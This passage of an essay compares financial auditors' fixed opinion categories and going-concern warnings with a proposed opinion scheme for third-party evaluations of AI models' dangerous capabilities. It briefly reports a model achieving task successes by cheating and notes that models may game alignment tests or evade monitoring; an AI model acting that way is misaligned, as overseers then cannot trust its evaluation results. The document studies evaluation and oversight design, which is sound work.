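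The international test is whether there is a "material uncertainty", meaning that events or conditions are likely enough and serious enough that the company may be unable to pay its debts and carry on in the normal course of business unless management's plans work. Neither test specifies a probability, so a reader can't tell whether an auditor who has substantial doubt thinks the chance of failure is 20% or 70%.

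For both, what happens to the opinion depends mainly on how honestly the company has described its troubles. The international rules appear in full in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), a national edition of the IAASB's text:

| Auditor's conclusion | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Material uncertainty, adequately disclosed in the accounts | Unmodified, with a separate section on the uncertainty |
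| Material uncertainty, not adequately disclosed | Qualified or adverse |
| The company should not have used the going-concern assumption at all | Adverse |

The revised standard applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, it first applies to the 2027 accounts, most of which will appear in early 2028. The IAASB (2025) presented the revision as a response to corporate failures that had raised questions about what auditors were responsible for.

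One change is to the period management's assessment must cover. According to Ciferi's comparison of the two versions, the minimum used to be twelve months from the date of the accounts and is now twelve months from the date the company approves them. Suppose Pellam's financial year ends on 31 December 2027, the board approves the accounts on 15 April 2028, and a $30 million loan falls due on 1 March 2029. The old minimum period would have ended two months before the loan was due. The new one runs to 15 April 2029, so management has to show how Pellam will repay or refinance the loan.

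Auditors will also have to examine management's assessment every year, even if nothing looks wrong, and consider whether managers are being too optimistic. If a company relies on its owner or another backer for money, the auditor needs evidence that the backer is willing and able to pay.

Until now, silence about going concern in an audit report has usually meant that the auditor had no serious doubt, though the PCAOB warns American readers not to treat silence as assurance. The revised international standard requires an auditor with no such doubt to state that the audit has not identified a material uncertainty, and that this isn't a guarantee. For listed companies, if the decision was close and depended on significant judgments by management, the auditor must also describe how the audit tested those judgments. This should help readers distinguish close cases from routine ones, which the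 old reports often didn't.

### What an auditor can't write

The IAASB wants audit reports to be consistent so that they are easier to understand and unusual cases stand out. An auditor who modifies an opinion must put "Qualified Opinion", "Adverse Opinion" or "Disclaimer of Opinion" in the heading, so readers can tell that something is wrong without reading closely.

The auditor can't soften the message either. The IAASB rules out the phrase "subject to" in a qualified opinion because it isn't clear or forceful enough. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion on the accounts as a whole can't add that one part, such as the balance sheet, is fine under the same accounting rules. The PCAOB forbids conditional wording in a going-concern warning, such as "unless the Company is able to obtain financial support, there is substantial doubt". The auditor must decide whether the doubt exists now and,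 if it does, state it without conditions. American auditors also can't use a critical audit matter to play down their responsibility for the opinion.

These rules protect the auditor as well as the reader. Pellam's managers can't ask for gentler wording, because the wording of each opinion is fixed. They can still dispute which opinion applies, by arguing that a $3 million error isn't material or that a much larger one isn't pervasive.

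The drawback is that readers can't tell how confident the auditor was. If one auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a material error has slipped through, and another thinks the chance is 4%, they sign the same sentence as long as both consider the risk low enough for reasonable assurance. A clean opinion is worded the same way whether a company's accounts were superb or only just passed. Auditors also can't use the opinion to report a hunch. An auditor who suspects that managers are hiding something has to investigate until the suspicion is resolved or the lack of evidence justifies modifying the opinion.

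Readers learn much more about a particular company from a modified report than from a clean one, because the auditor has to explain the problem. Even an auditor who has already given an adverse opinion must describe any other problems that would have required a modification. Almost all companies get a clean report, which has no such explanation.

### Why American investors rarely see a modified opinion

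The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires listed companies to file audited accounts. According to the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*, its staff do not accept accounts if the auditor has qualified the opinion because of missing evidence or the accounting principles used. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) also rules out adverse opinions and disclaimers. A company can ask for a waiver before it files, but the staff rarely grant one.

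The SEC has long policed qualifications in auditors' opinions. In *Accounting Series Release No. 115* (1970), it objected that some companies wanting to sell securities had filed opinions with qualifications so serious that the opinions might not meet SEC rules.

If a company files accounts with a modified opinion, the SEC treats the filing as late. The company can then lose the use of Form S-3, a short form that makes it quicker to sell new shares. Lenders may also react. In 2016, any opinion other than a clean one could have put the drug company Valeant in default on substantial loans, according to Audit Analytics.

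Modified opinions are therefore extremely rare in American filings. US public companies received 11 qualified opinions between 2000 and 2016. If auditors issued about 7,000 opinions a year, roughly the rate in more recent data, that is about one in 10,000. Disclaimers are also rare, and Audit Analytics' *Review Notes* lists them among the opinions that accountants mostly see in textbooks.

Going-concern warnings, which the SEC does accept, are common. The *2023 Going Concerns Report* (2023) counted 1,816 for the 2022 financial year, or 24.3% of all opinions. Shell companies that raise money to buy another business inflated that figure, because they typically have to return the money if they don't find one in time. But the share was already about a fifth in 2018. American auditors evidently do give bad news when the rules let a company file its accounts with the news attached. (Whether these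 warnings move share prices is a separate question.)

Auditors may often find material errors even though they rarely issue qualified opinions, because a company can correct its accounts to avoid one. Faced with that threat, Pellam would almost certainly cut the value of its old bicycles by $3 million and get a clean opinion. Investors would see the correct profit of $17 million, which is what they most need, but they wouldn't find out that managers had first reported $20 million or how hard the managers had resisted the change.

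Fixed opinions work less well when the problem is missing evidence, because the company can't always supply it. In a lawsuit, for example, an auditor needs to know how likely the company is to lose and how much that might cost, but the company's lawyers usually won't answer frankly because the other side could use their answer in court. Big companies face many lawsuits, yet researchers who searched for qualified opinions of this kind found only one after 2000, at a small company called International Environmental Management. Other companies' auditors may have found the evidence elsewhere, or some may have given clean opinions without it because a qualified opinion would have done their clients so much damage. Readers can't tell which happened from the clean reports.

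The American bar on adverse opinions has one important exception. Auditors of larger listed companies also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. This opinion can be adverse even when the opinion on the accounts is clean, and the SEC doesn't reject the filing because of it. Investors can learn that this year's figures are right but the system behind them is unreliable. This useful distinction is close to the one METR was trying to make about Anthropic's staff survey.

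### Do critical audit matters tell investors anything new?

Since nearly every company gets the same clean opinion, regulators have tried to make the rest of the report more informative. Britain began in 2013 by requiring auditors of large listed companies to describe the risks of misstatement that had most affected the audit. The PCAOB added critical audit matters to American reports in 2017, and the largest companies' auditors began reporting them in 2019. The PCAOB said it wanted to make reports "more relevant to investors" by requiring more information about the audit.

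The British evidence is discouraging. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared companies that had switched to the longer report with others that had kept the old one, over the four years around the change. It found no significant effect on how investors reacted to the reports, on audit fees or on audit quality. Differences in what the longer reports contained didn't seem to matter either.

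Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022) checked whether the null result in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* could mean that their study was too small to detect an effect. They calculated that they would probably have detected a price movement of about 0.19% for each additional risk. A smaller effect would hardly matter to most investors.

Lennox and colleagues then tested three explanations for the lack of a reaction. Investors might have needed more time to absorb the information, but share prices didn't respond over longer periods either. The auditors might have listed irrelevant risks, but the risks they listed were related to how investors valued the companies' figures. The evidence fit only the third explanation, that investors already knew about the risks. When companies had disclosed a risk before the audit report appeared, they had mostly done so in earlier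 earnings announcements or annual reports.

American studies have mostly had similar results. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, Burke and colleagues (2023) found that critical audit matters generally gave the market no new information, although investors reacted badly to unexpected ones. Huang's *Do Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Impact Investor Behaviour?* found no average effect on share prices or trading, but a negative reaction at companies that many investors were already betting against.

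Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor describing a critical audit matter isn't expected to reveal anything the company hasn't made public, unless readers need it to understand why the matter was critical or how they addressed it in the audit. The auditor can explain that Pellam's stock was hard to value, but doesn't have to say whether management's figure was at the optimistic end of the range, which investors would probably much rather know.

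Some evidence suggests the extra text matters in other ways. Burke and colleagues found that companies changed the related footnotes in their accounts when they knew the auditor would write about the same subject. If the new footnotes are better, investors benefit even if they learn nothing from the auditor's text. In laboratory experiments, people also used the auditors' disclosures when making investment decisions, but they had far less other information than professional investors do.

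Investors may also misread these disclosures. *Critical Audit Matters* (2022) reports that companies with more extensive disclosures had more volatile share prices, and raises the possibility that investors wrongly took long disclosures as a sign of danger. I would not put much weight on this, because complicated businesses probably have both longer disclosures and more volatile shares.

Investors may overlook useful warnings too. UT Austin's *Investors May Be Missing Hidden Warnings in Audit Reports* (2015) describes a study by researchers at two American universities of more than 30,000 clean audit reports from 2000 to 2009, before critical audit matters existed. Companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later if the auditor had added explanatory language to the clean opinion. The auditors may not have known that anything was wrong, but the added language still gave some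 indication of where errors were likely.

American regulators are still deciding what to do about critical audit matters. According to Ho's *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*, the PCAOB published a report in January 2026 in which its Investor Advisory Group called for better critical audit matters and described British disclosures as superior. In June the PCAOB asked for public comment on its future priorities, with critical audit matters among the possible topics. CAQ (2026) reported in September that the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, advised against a new project on them.

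## What opinion categories for AI evaluations would need

No evaluator of AI models uses a fixed set of opinions like a financial auditor's. Nobody has adopted or proposed the scheme below as a whole. It starts from the auditors' decision table and adds parts of several published proposals, and is then applied to a real review and an invented test.

### The claim comes first

Auditors give opinions on accounts that a company's managers have prepared. In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to those accounts is a specific claim by the developer, such as "this model is below our hacking threshold". An opinion on whether a model is "safe" would be much harder to interpret, because "safe" has no agreed definition.

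The claim also has to be precise enough for a test to disprove. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety configuration and how the company deploys the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between claims about the most a model can do, claims about how well its safeguards hold up, and comparisons between models. These need different tests. For example, a fair comparison gives every model the same tools and budget, but that setup may not show the most that any of them can do.

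The evaluator should also state its level of access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the responses, possibly from a version without safeguards, but gets little information about the model. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's inner workings and train it further.

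Calder, the invented developer, might therefore claim that on 1 March its model, without safeguards, could complete fewer than 20% of a defined class of hacking tasks when given the tools and budget of a capable attacker. This wording is clumsier than "below our threshold", but an evaluator can test it.

### Adapting the audit table

The auditors' table allows for two kinds of problem, a misstatement or a lack of evidence. An evaluator can face a third, a result that is too close to call even though the evaluator had all the access it wanted and ran the test properly. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents that do research, covers this case with an "inconclusive" verdict, alongside "pass", "refuted" and "not evaluated". The auditor has to attribute an inconclusive verdict either to statistical uncertainty or to an incomplete audit.

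The table below gives those two reasons separate rows:

| What the evaluator finds | Problem affects one part of the claim | Problem affects the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| The results contradict the claim | Qualified | Contradicted |
| The results are too close to call | Qualified | Unsettled |
| The evaluator can't get the evidence it needs | Qualified | Disclaimer |

If the evaluator finds none of these problems, the opinion is "supported". A qualified opinion might be that Calder's claim holds except for attacks on industrial equipment, which the evaluator could not test. Readers could still rely on the rest of the claim.

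"Supported" can be bad news about the model. OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI's results bore out, would get this opinion.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead makes inadequate access to perform the evaluation the lowest of four grades, using language adapted from financial auditing. The next grade is for adequate access but a failure to meet the industry's basic expectations. This ranking gives a developer no reason to prefer refusing access to failing the test, but it also places a developer that withheld something for good security reasons below one whose system failed. Keeping the disclaimer off the scale is fairer, though it deters refusals less. Kim and colleagues tried their framework on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, so it has not yet been tested on a dangerous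 capability.

### Where METR's review fits badly

METR's review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a hard case for this table. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but not the report's evidence for it. Since METR had enough evidence from elsewhere and nothing contradicted the conclusion, the opinion would be "supported", which is the same opinion a developer with excellent evidence would get.

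An evaluator could borrow the American auditors' idea of a separate opinion on internal controls by adding a second line on whether the developer's own evidence was adequate. METR's review would then read "claim supported, developer's evidence inadequate", which is close to what METR wrote.

An opinion also needs to give both the date of the claim and the date of the latest evidence, because new evidence can change the opinion even if the claim and the model stay the same. METR relied partly on months of public use, which Anthropic could not have known about when it made its claim. An evaluator might have called that claim unsettled in February and supported in May.

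A second line and an extra date can't fix the problems with the claim itself. "Very low" has no number, so it's unclear what result would contradict it. The claim also covered research in any field, and Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. METR thought the proxy was probably sound but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A strict evaluator might have qualified its opinion for that reason alone.

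### Fifty tasks

Calder's claim is easier. Suppose the evaluator has several hundred tasks of the right kind, picks 50 at random and gives the model one attempt at each. A different 50 would have given a slightly different score, so the evaluator calculates a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true success rate that works well with small samples. If the model succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the ends of the interval are

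(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. The evaluator supports the claim if the whole interval is below 20%, contradicts it if the whole interval is above 20%, and otherwise calls it unsettled.

| Result | 95% interval | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | 1% to 13% | Supported |
| 6 successes | 6% to 24% | Unsettled |
| 18 successes | 24% to 50% | Contradicted |
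| Calder refuses access to a version without safeguards | None for the version in the claim | Disclaimer |

Six successes would not be strong evidence that the true rate is below 20%, because a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would score six or lower about one time in ten. Calder might still feel unfairly treated, since 12% is well below 20%.

The unsettled range is wide, from 5 successes to 15. A model with a true rate of 10%, half the limit, would get a "supported" opinion only 43% of the time. With 200 tasks, the same model would get one about 97% of the time, so a developer that is confident in its claim has a good reason to pay for a longer test. The evaluator should fix the number of tasks beforehand, because otherwise it could keep adding tasks until the opinion changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the test plan in advance for similar reasons.

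If Calder offers only the commercial version, the evaluator can learn very little from two successes in 50, because the model may have refused the other 48 tasks. Eighteen successes would still contradict the claim, since removing the safeguards would hardly make the model worse at hacking. If Calder withholds the version without safeguards, the evaluator may therefore be unable to give a "supported" opinion, but can still report that the tests contradict the claim.

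Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An evaluator who issues a disclaimer reports what Calder refused to provide, but does not treat the refusal as evidence that the success rate is above 20%.

### Two successes from a weak setup

The interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for a weak setup. If the evaluator got its two successes with a weak setup, another team with better tools and ten times the budget might get 18 on the same 50 tasks. That team's interval would start at 24%, above the first interval's upper limit of 13%. Running 5,000 tasks with the weak setup would have narrowed the first interval without correcting the underestimate.

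Real differences can also be large. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. When a score is still rising with the budget, OpenAI advises evaluators to describe it as performance under that setup, not as the limit of the model's ability.

Under the candidate scheme, an evaluator should not support a claim about a model's limits while more effort is still raising the model's score. The evaluator can call the claim unsettled, or the developer can narrow the claim to a stated budget. Many claims about long hacking tasks would remain unsettled for now. Developers would dislike that label, but it would be accurate.

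OpenAI also asks evaluators to test its models at least once with Codex, its own coding agent, instead of relying only on a stripped-down interface. A better setup will usually make a model look more dangerous, so this advice is unlikely to make the results more reassuring, although a developer's advice on how to test its own models deserves some suspicion.

"Contradicted" opinions need checking as well. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, meaning it could complete, with a specified reliability, tasks that take a person about that long. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR excluded the successes the model had achieved by cheating. If OpenAI had claimed a time horizon below ten hours, the first estimate would have counted against the claim and the second would have supported it.

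### How confident the evaluator is

A reader who sees only "supported" can't tell how hard the evaluator looked. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear:

| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
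| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with internal documents, staff interviews and reruns of some company tests | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and the right to examine anything | The company has had no secret training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
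| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by teams that assume the company may be trying to deceive them | The company has kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Completely new ways of cheating; compromised hardware suppliers |

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

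The assurance level describes the auditor's confidence in the verdict, so an auditor could, in principle, conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Readers should see both the level and the verdict, because "contradicted" at AAL-3 would be very bad news for a developer, while "supported" at AAL-1 would be only mildly good news.

An audit's level limits which verdicts the evaluator can give. An AAL-1 audit can miss capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation, so it can't establish that a model is unable to do something. If an AAL-1 evaluator finds 18 genuine successes, it can confidently contradict Calder's claim. If it finds two, it should write only that it found nothing to contradict the claim, as an accountant does after a limited review of half-year accounts. Evaluators should use "supported" for claims about a model's limits only at AAL-2 or above.

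### What fixed categories would achieve

The clearest benefit of opinion categories is that other people could base rules on them. A bank's contract with Calder could let the bank stop using the model if an evaluator contradicts a safety claim or disclaims an opinion. A contract that depended on a paragraph of careful prose would be much harder to write, because the two sides would argue about what the paragraph meant.

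A disclaimer would also make a refusal visible. An evaluator that gets only three days of access and no version of the model without safeguards can explain this in its methods section, but few people will read that far. With "Disclaimer" in the heading, an official who read only the heading would at least know that the evaluator hadn't cleared the model.

As in financial auditing, fixed wording leaves less room to negotiate adjectives. But Calder could still get an easier test by claiming "under 30%" instead of "under 20%". So categories such as "supported" would make developers comparable only if they made the same claims.

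### Europe's attempt at fixed opinions

The European Union has already tried something like this for large online platforms. Independent auditors must check every year whether these platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the auditors to give a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal obligations negative.

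As a result, almost every platform receives a negative overall opinion. KPMG's *2024 Digital Services Act (DSA) audit reports benchmark* counted 19 negative opinions in the second year, against one positive and one positive with comments. Yet only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would have less than a 5% chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion. Because nearly every platform fails, the overall grade is about as uninformative as a clean opinion that nearly every company gets.

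Some auditors have in effect added opinion categories that the regulation lacks. The audit report that Google (2025) published marks some obligations as "negative – except for", meaning partial compliance. The regulation also has no disclaimer category, and auditors who cannot reach a conclusion are only required to explain why. But KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* records two overall disclaimers in the first year, which it links to the Commission's own investigations of the platforms.

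Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) could give the same grade without being comparable. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let users declare commercial content. The auditors found all eight compliant, although they seemed to understand the obligation differently and tested it with different degrees of rigour. For the vaguer duties to assess and reduce risks, auditors mostly made only procedural checks, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

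A positive conclusion could also be doubtful. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that X's auditor found that X had met its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had accused X in preliminary charges of breaching that duty.

An AI scheme can avoid some of these problems by giving one opinion per claim, with no overall grade, and by including qualified opinions and disclaimers from the start. The comparability problem is harder to solve because it comes from a lack of shared criteria. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no criteria that are both sufficiently detailed and universally accepted. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on AI system audits, found that criteria varied significantly and that more than half the documents did not specify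 who the auditor should be.

Using the developer's own claim as the criterion gives the evaluator something definite to test before the whole field agrees on a standard, but it only partly solves the problem. The developer still supplies the criterion, much as platforms supply the benchmarks that European auditors start from, so someone else has to decide whether the claim is worth making.

### Do coarse grades hide too much?

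Under the candidate scheme, four successes in 50 tasks support Calder's claim, but five leave it unsettled. One task can therefore change the opinion, while a model with no successes gets the same opinion as a model with four.

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) gives one reason certifiers use such coarse grades. It shows that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. Buyers think badly of a seller with no certificate, so sellers will pay for one even if it conveys very little, and the certifier can capture a large share of the gains. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

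METR takes no payment from AI companies, so Lizzeri's profit motive doesn't apply to it directly. But an evaluator that hopes a developer will invite it back has a similar reason to prefer grades that don't embarrass any developer.

Coarse grades can also serve the public. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) considers a certifier that wants only to inform the public but can't force sellers to apply. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each seller knows its own quality, and applying costs 0.4 on the same scale. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 0.8 find it worth applying. If it sets a pass mark of 0.5 and publishes no scores, everyone above 0.5 applies, because passing raises a seller's apparent quality from 0.25 to 0.75. The public's average squared error in estimating quality falls by about half, from 0.043 to 0.021.

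In this example, a mixed system lowers the error further, to 0.011. The certifier gives a plain pass to sellers between 0.4 and 0.8 and publishes exact scores above that.

The argument for coarse grades depends on certification being voluntary. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels they found had fine or exact grades. Evaluators that can test a model only if its developer invites them therefore have some reason to keep their grades coarse. An institute that can download an open-weight model doesn't have that reason, and neither would an auditor whose work was required by law.

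Certifiers can also give sellers a reason to improve their products. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* finds that, when sellers can choose the quality of their products, a certifier can do this with either full or partial disclosure. Even a coarse opinion such as "contradicted" could still push Calder to fix its safeguards.

For dangerous capabilities, the better compromise is to publish the number of successes and the interval next to the category. Readers can then see that four and five successes are almost the same result. Some developers may be less willing to take part, but without the numbers, defenders would not know how close a model was to the threshold.

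### What a clean grade leaves out

People may read "supported" as "safe". METR had to correct a similar misreading after its early work with developers, explaining in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". METR described that work as informal pilots.

Putting the claim in the heading would help. "Supported: under 20% on this class of hacking tasks" is harder to misread than "Supported", and the evaluator can add that it gives no opinion on other dangers. But Calder may have other models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the problem that an accurate opinion on a well-controlled flagship product misleads people who take it to represent the whole company. A more specific heading can't solve this problem, and the evaluator would need much wider access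 to give an opinion on the company.

Opinions on AI also go out of date faster than opinions on accounts. A company's 2027 accounts cover a year that is over, but a developer can give a model new tools or relax its filters the day after the evaluator finishes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest "live certification", in which the auditor flags or downgrades a certificate after a material change until someone has reviewed the change.

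The difficulty is deciding which changes are material, since the field has no consensus on this. Even if Calder changes nothing, attackers may get better tools or cheaper tokens. The opinion would still be correct about 1 March but less and less useful to a customer. A sensible rule might make it lapse after a new version, a major change in tools or six months, whichever came first. (The six months is a guess, and the right period may be shorter for hacking than for biology.)

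### Evidence before verdicts

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing safety claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to game them.

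Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence in different ways and publish as much of it as they could. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could judge for themselves whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

She gives three reasons. AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Other people could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

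Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, accepts that full transparency is impossible. When METR published its August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not release its prompts or code.

Her argument is convincing for claims like "the risk is very low". METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey was useful mainly because it described the flawed questions, which a verdict of "supported" alone would have hidden. Her argument is weaker for a claim like Calder's, which has a number, a class of tasks and a test that could prove it wrong. Many readers also need a verdict. A hospital choosing an AI supplier is unlikely to read fifty pages of evidence, however transparent. Evaluators could therefore begin with categories for measurable capabilities, publish the evidence alongside, and assess broad claims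 about loss of control in prose.

### Who would set the rules

The candidate scheme leaves many choices open, and a developer would have a view on all of them. For example, with a 90% interval instead of a 95% one, five successes out of 50 would move from "unsettled" to "supported", so Calder would prefer 90%. Someone also has to decide how much elicitation is enough, which claims developers must make and when an opinion lapses. If each evaluator settles these questions with each developer, they will negotiate over the test instead of the adjectives.

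This is the main case for a standards board. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposed one for AI audits, drawing on the experience of the PCAOB. The board could be part of a public agency or a separate public-interest body. It would monitor auditors and set the expected scope and standards of their work, and could discipline those who broke the rules. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar body that would certify auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials if necessary. It might also run a public tracker of each company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

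A board could make things worse if the industry captured it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that companies may shape standards to suit themselves, and that superficially rigorous audits can distract from harms or even excuse them. OpenAI hopes its guidance will inform national and international standards. Much of the guidance is sensible, but the people who write the final rules should be independent of the companies those rules will cover.

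The other problem is that traditional standards change over years, while AI capabilities change within months, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Rules that are too rigid will lead auditors to tick boxes and miss real risks, but developers will exploit overly flexible ones to shop for favourable opinions. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting durable goals and letting practices evolve. A board could keep the categories and their wording stable for years, so that people learn what they mean, and revise the minimum token budget every few months.

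Creating a board with legal powers would take time. Meanwhile, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent checks on audit quality. One check would be whether reports meet AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations under which evaluators disclose who they are, what they covered, and any limits on their access or on what they may publish.

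## Market reactions to audit warnings and whether they hasten failure

Fixed wording makes a verdict easy to act on, but people may then react to the label as well as to the facts behind it. Going-concern warnings are the best place to study this because auditors have issued thousands of them in nearly the same words. Researchers can check how each company's share price moved after the warning and whether the company went bankrupt. Estimating how many of the bankrupt companies would have survived without the warning is much harder.

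### What happens to the share price

Early studies disagreed about whether investors care about these warnings. *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (Menon and Williams, 2010) used a much larger sample and found negative excess returns when companies disclosed a warning, meaning that their shares did worse than expected given the wider market. The fall was larger if the auditor's report mentioned trouble getting finance or if the warning itself put the company in breach of a loan agreement.

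An auditor who mentions a financing problem may have seen letters from the bank that investors haven't, so the report may tell them something new. The warning can also do harm if it puts the company in breach of its loan agreement, because the lender gains new rights, such as demanding its money back early. Investors who sell for that reason are reacting to the harm as well as the information.

The size of the fall depends partly on who is trading. Prices fell by 3.6% on the announcement when small investors were net buyers, but by at least 9% when they were net sellers. Some small investors may treat shares in a nearly bankrupt company as lottery tickets.

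These figures probably overstate the warning's own effect on the day, because part of the drop is a reaction to the company's annual results. Most companies publish the warning with those results, which are usually very bad, and prices fall further when the two come out together than when the warning comes later.

Investors often expect a warning before it is issued, so the figures understate its effect. Huang and Yu, in *Does the market know?*, found that excess returns in the 30 days before a warning were 9.98% worse than at similar distressed companies. Suppose a share would be worth $10 without a warning and $8 with one, and investors put the chance of a warning at 80%. They will pay $8.40 beforehand, so the warning lowers the price by only 40 cents, although the share is worth $2 less than it would be without one.

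Prices also keep falling after a warning. *The Going‐Concern Market Anomaly* (Kausar, Taffler and Tan, 2009) found that shares drifted down by 14% in the year after a first-time warning issued between 1993 and 2005. When auditors later withdrew a warning, the market responded fully straight away. British investors seem to have been even slower to take in bad news. *In denial?* (Taffler, Lu and Kausar, 2004) found that British companies with warnings underperformed by 24% to 31% in the calendar year after publication, depending on the benchmark.

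The usual explanation for the drift is that investors underreact to the warning, and trading costs stop professionals from exploiting the mistake. But the drift could also reflect damage that takes months to appear, as lenders and suppliers respond to the warning one by one. Share prices alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

O'Reilly (2010), in *Do investors perceive the going‐concern opinion as useful for pricing stocks?*, avoided the problem of overlapping news by running an experiment. Financial analysts estimated the share price of a fictional company before and after seeing the auditor's opinion. O'Reilly varied the opinion and the views of industry specialists, which stood in for the market's existing expectations. The analysts treated a going-concern warning as relevant to the price even when it only confirmed the specialists' views.

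By contrast, investors mostly ignored critical audit matters because they already knew about the risks. The analysts may have given extra weight to the auditor's access to the company, and they may also have expected the warning to have consequences of its own.

### How a warning can sink a company

Pellam, a hypothetical bicycle maker, has had a bad year and has $6 million in cash. It buys $4 million of parts a month and pays for them two months later. Its auditor adds a going-concern warning to the annual report, and its suppliers start asking for cash on delivery. For the next two months, Pellam has to pay for new parts as well as those it bought earlier, which takes an extra $8 million. It runs out of money even though it is selling as many bicycles as before.

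A company's bank would probably react first to an auditor's warning. Some loan contracts automatically raise the interest rate after a warning, and others let the lender cancel a credit line. The credit-rating agency S&P also tends to downgrade companies that receive one. Customers have reason to leave because the company may not survive to honour its guarantees, and good staff can usually find safer jobs. *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues) quotes a lawyer who lists tighter loan terms, rating downgrades and customers lost to competitors among the possible consequences.

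A supplier that thinks Pellam is basically sound may still demand cash if it expects other suppliers to, because the last one to do so will be left with unpaid bills. The auditor's warning is public, so every supplier knows that the others have seen it.

A warning might also save a company by frightening its managers into selling a factory or persuading its owner to put in more money. A warning that hastens a failure is a concern only if the company would otherwise have recovered. If Pellam has no future and is losing $1 million a month, closing six months earlier leaves $6 million more for its creditors.

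### Selection and inducement

Companies with warnings fail much more often than companies without them, as anyone would expect if auditors are any good at their jobs. The difference has two parts:

P(fail | warned) − P(fail | not warned) = inducement + selection

inducement = P(fail | warned) − P₀(fail | warned)

selection = P₀(fail | warned) − P(fail | not warned)

P₀(fail | warned) is the share of warned companies that would have failed if their auditors had said nothing. Selection is the part of the gap in failure rates between warned and unwarned companies that arises because auditors warn about weaker companies, and the inducement effect is the part that the warnings cause.

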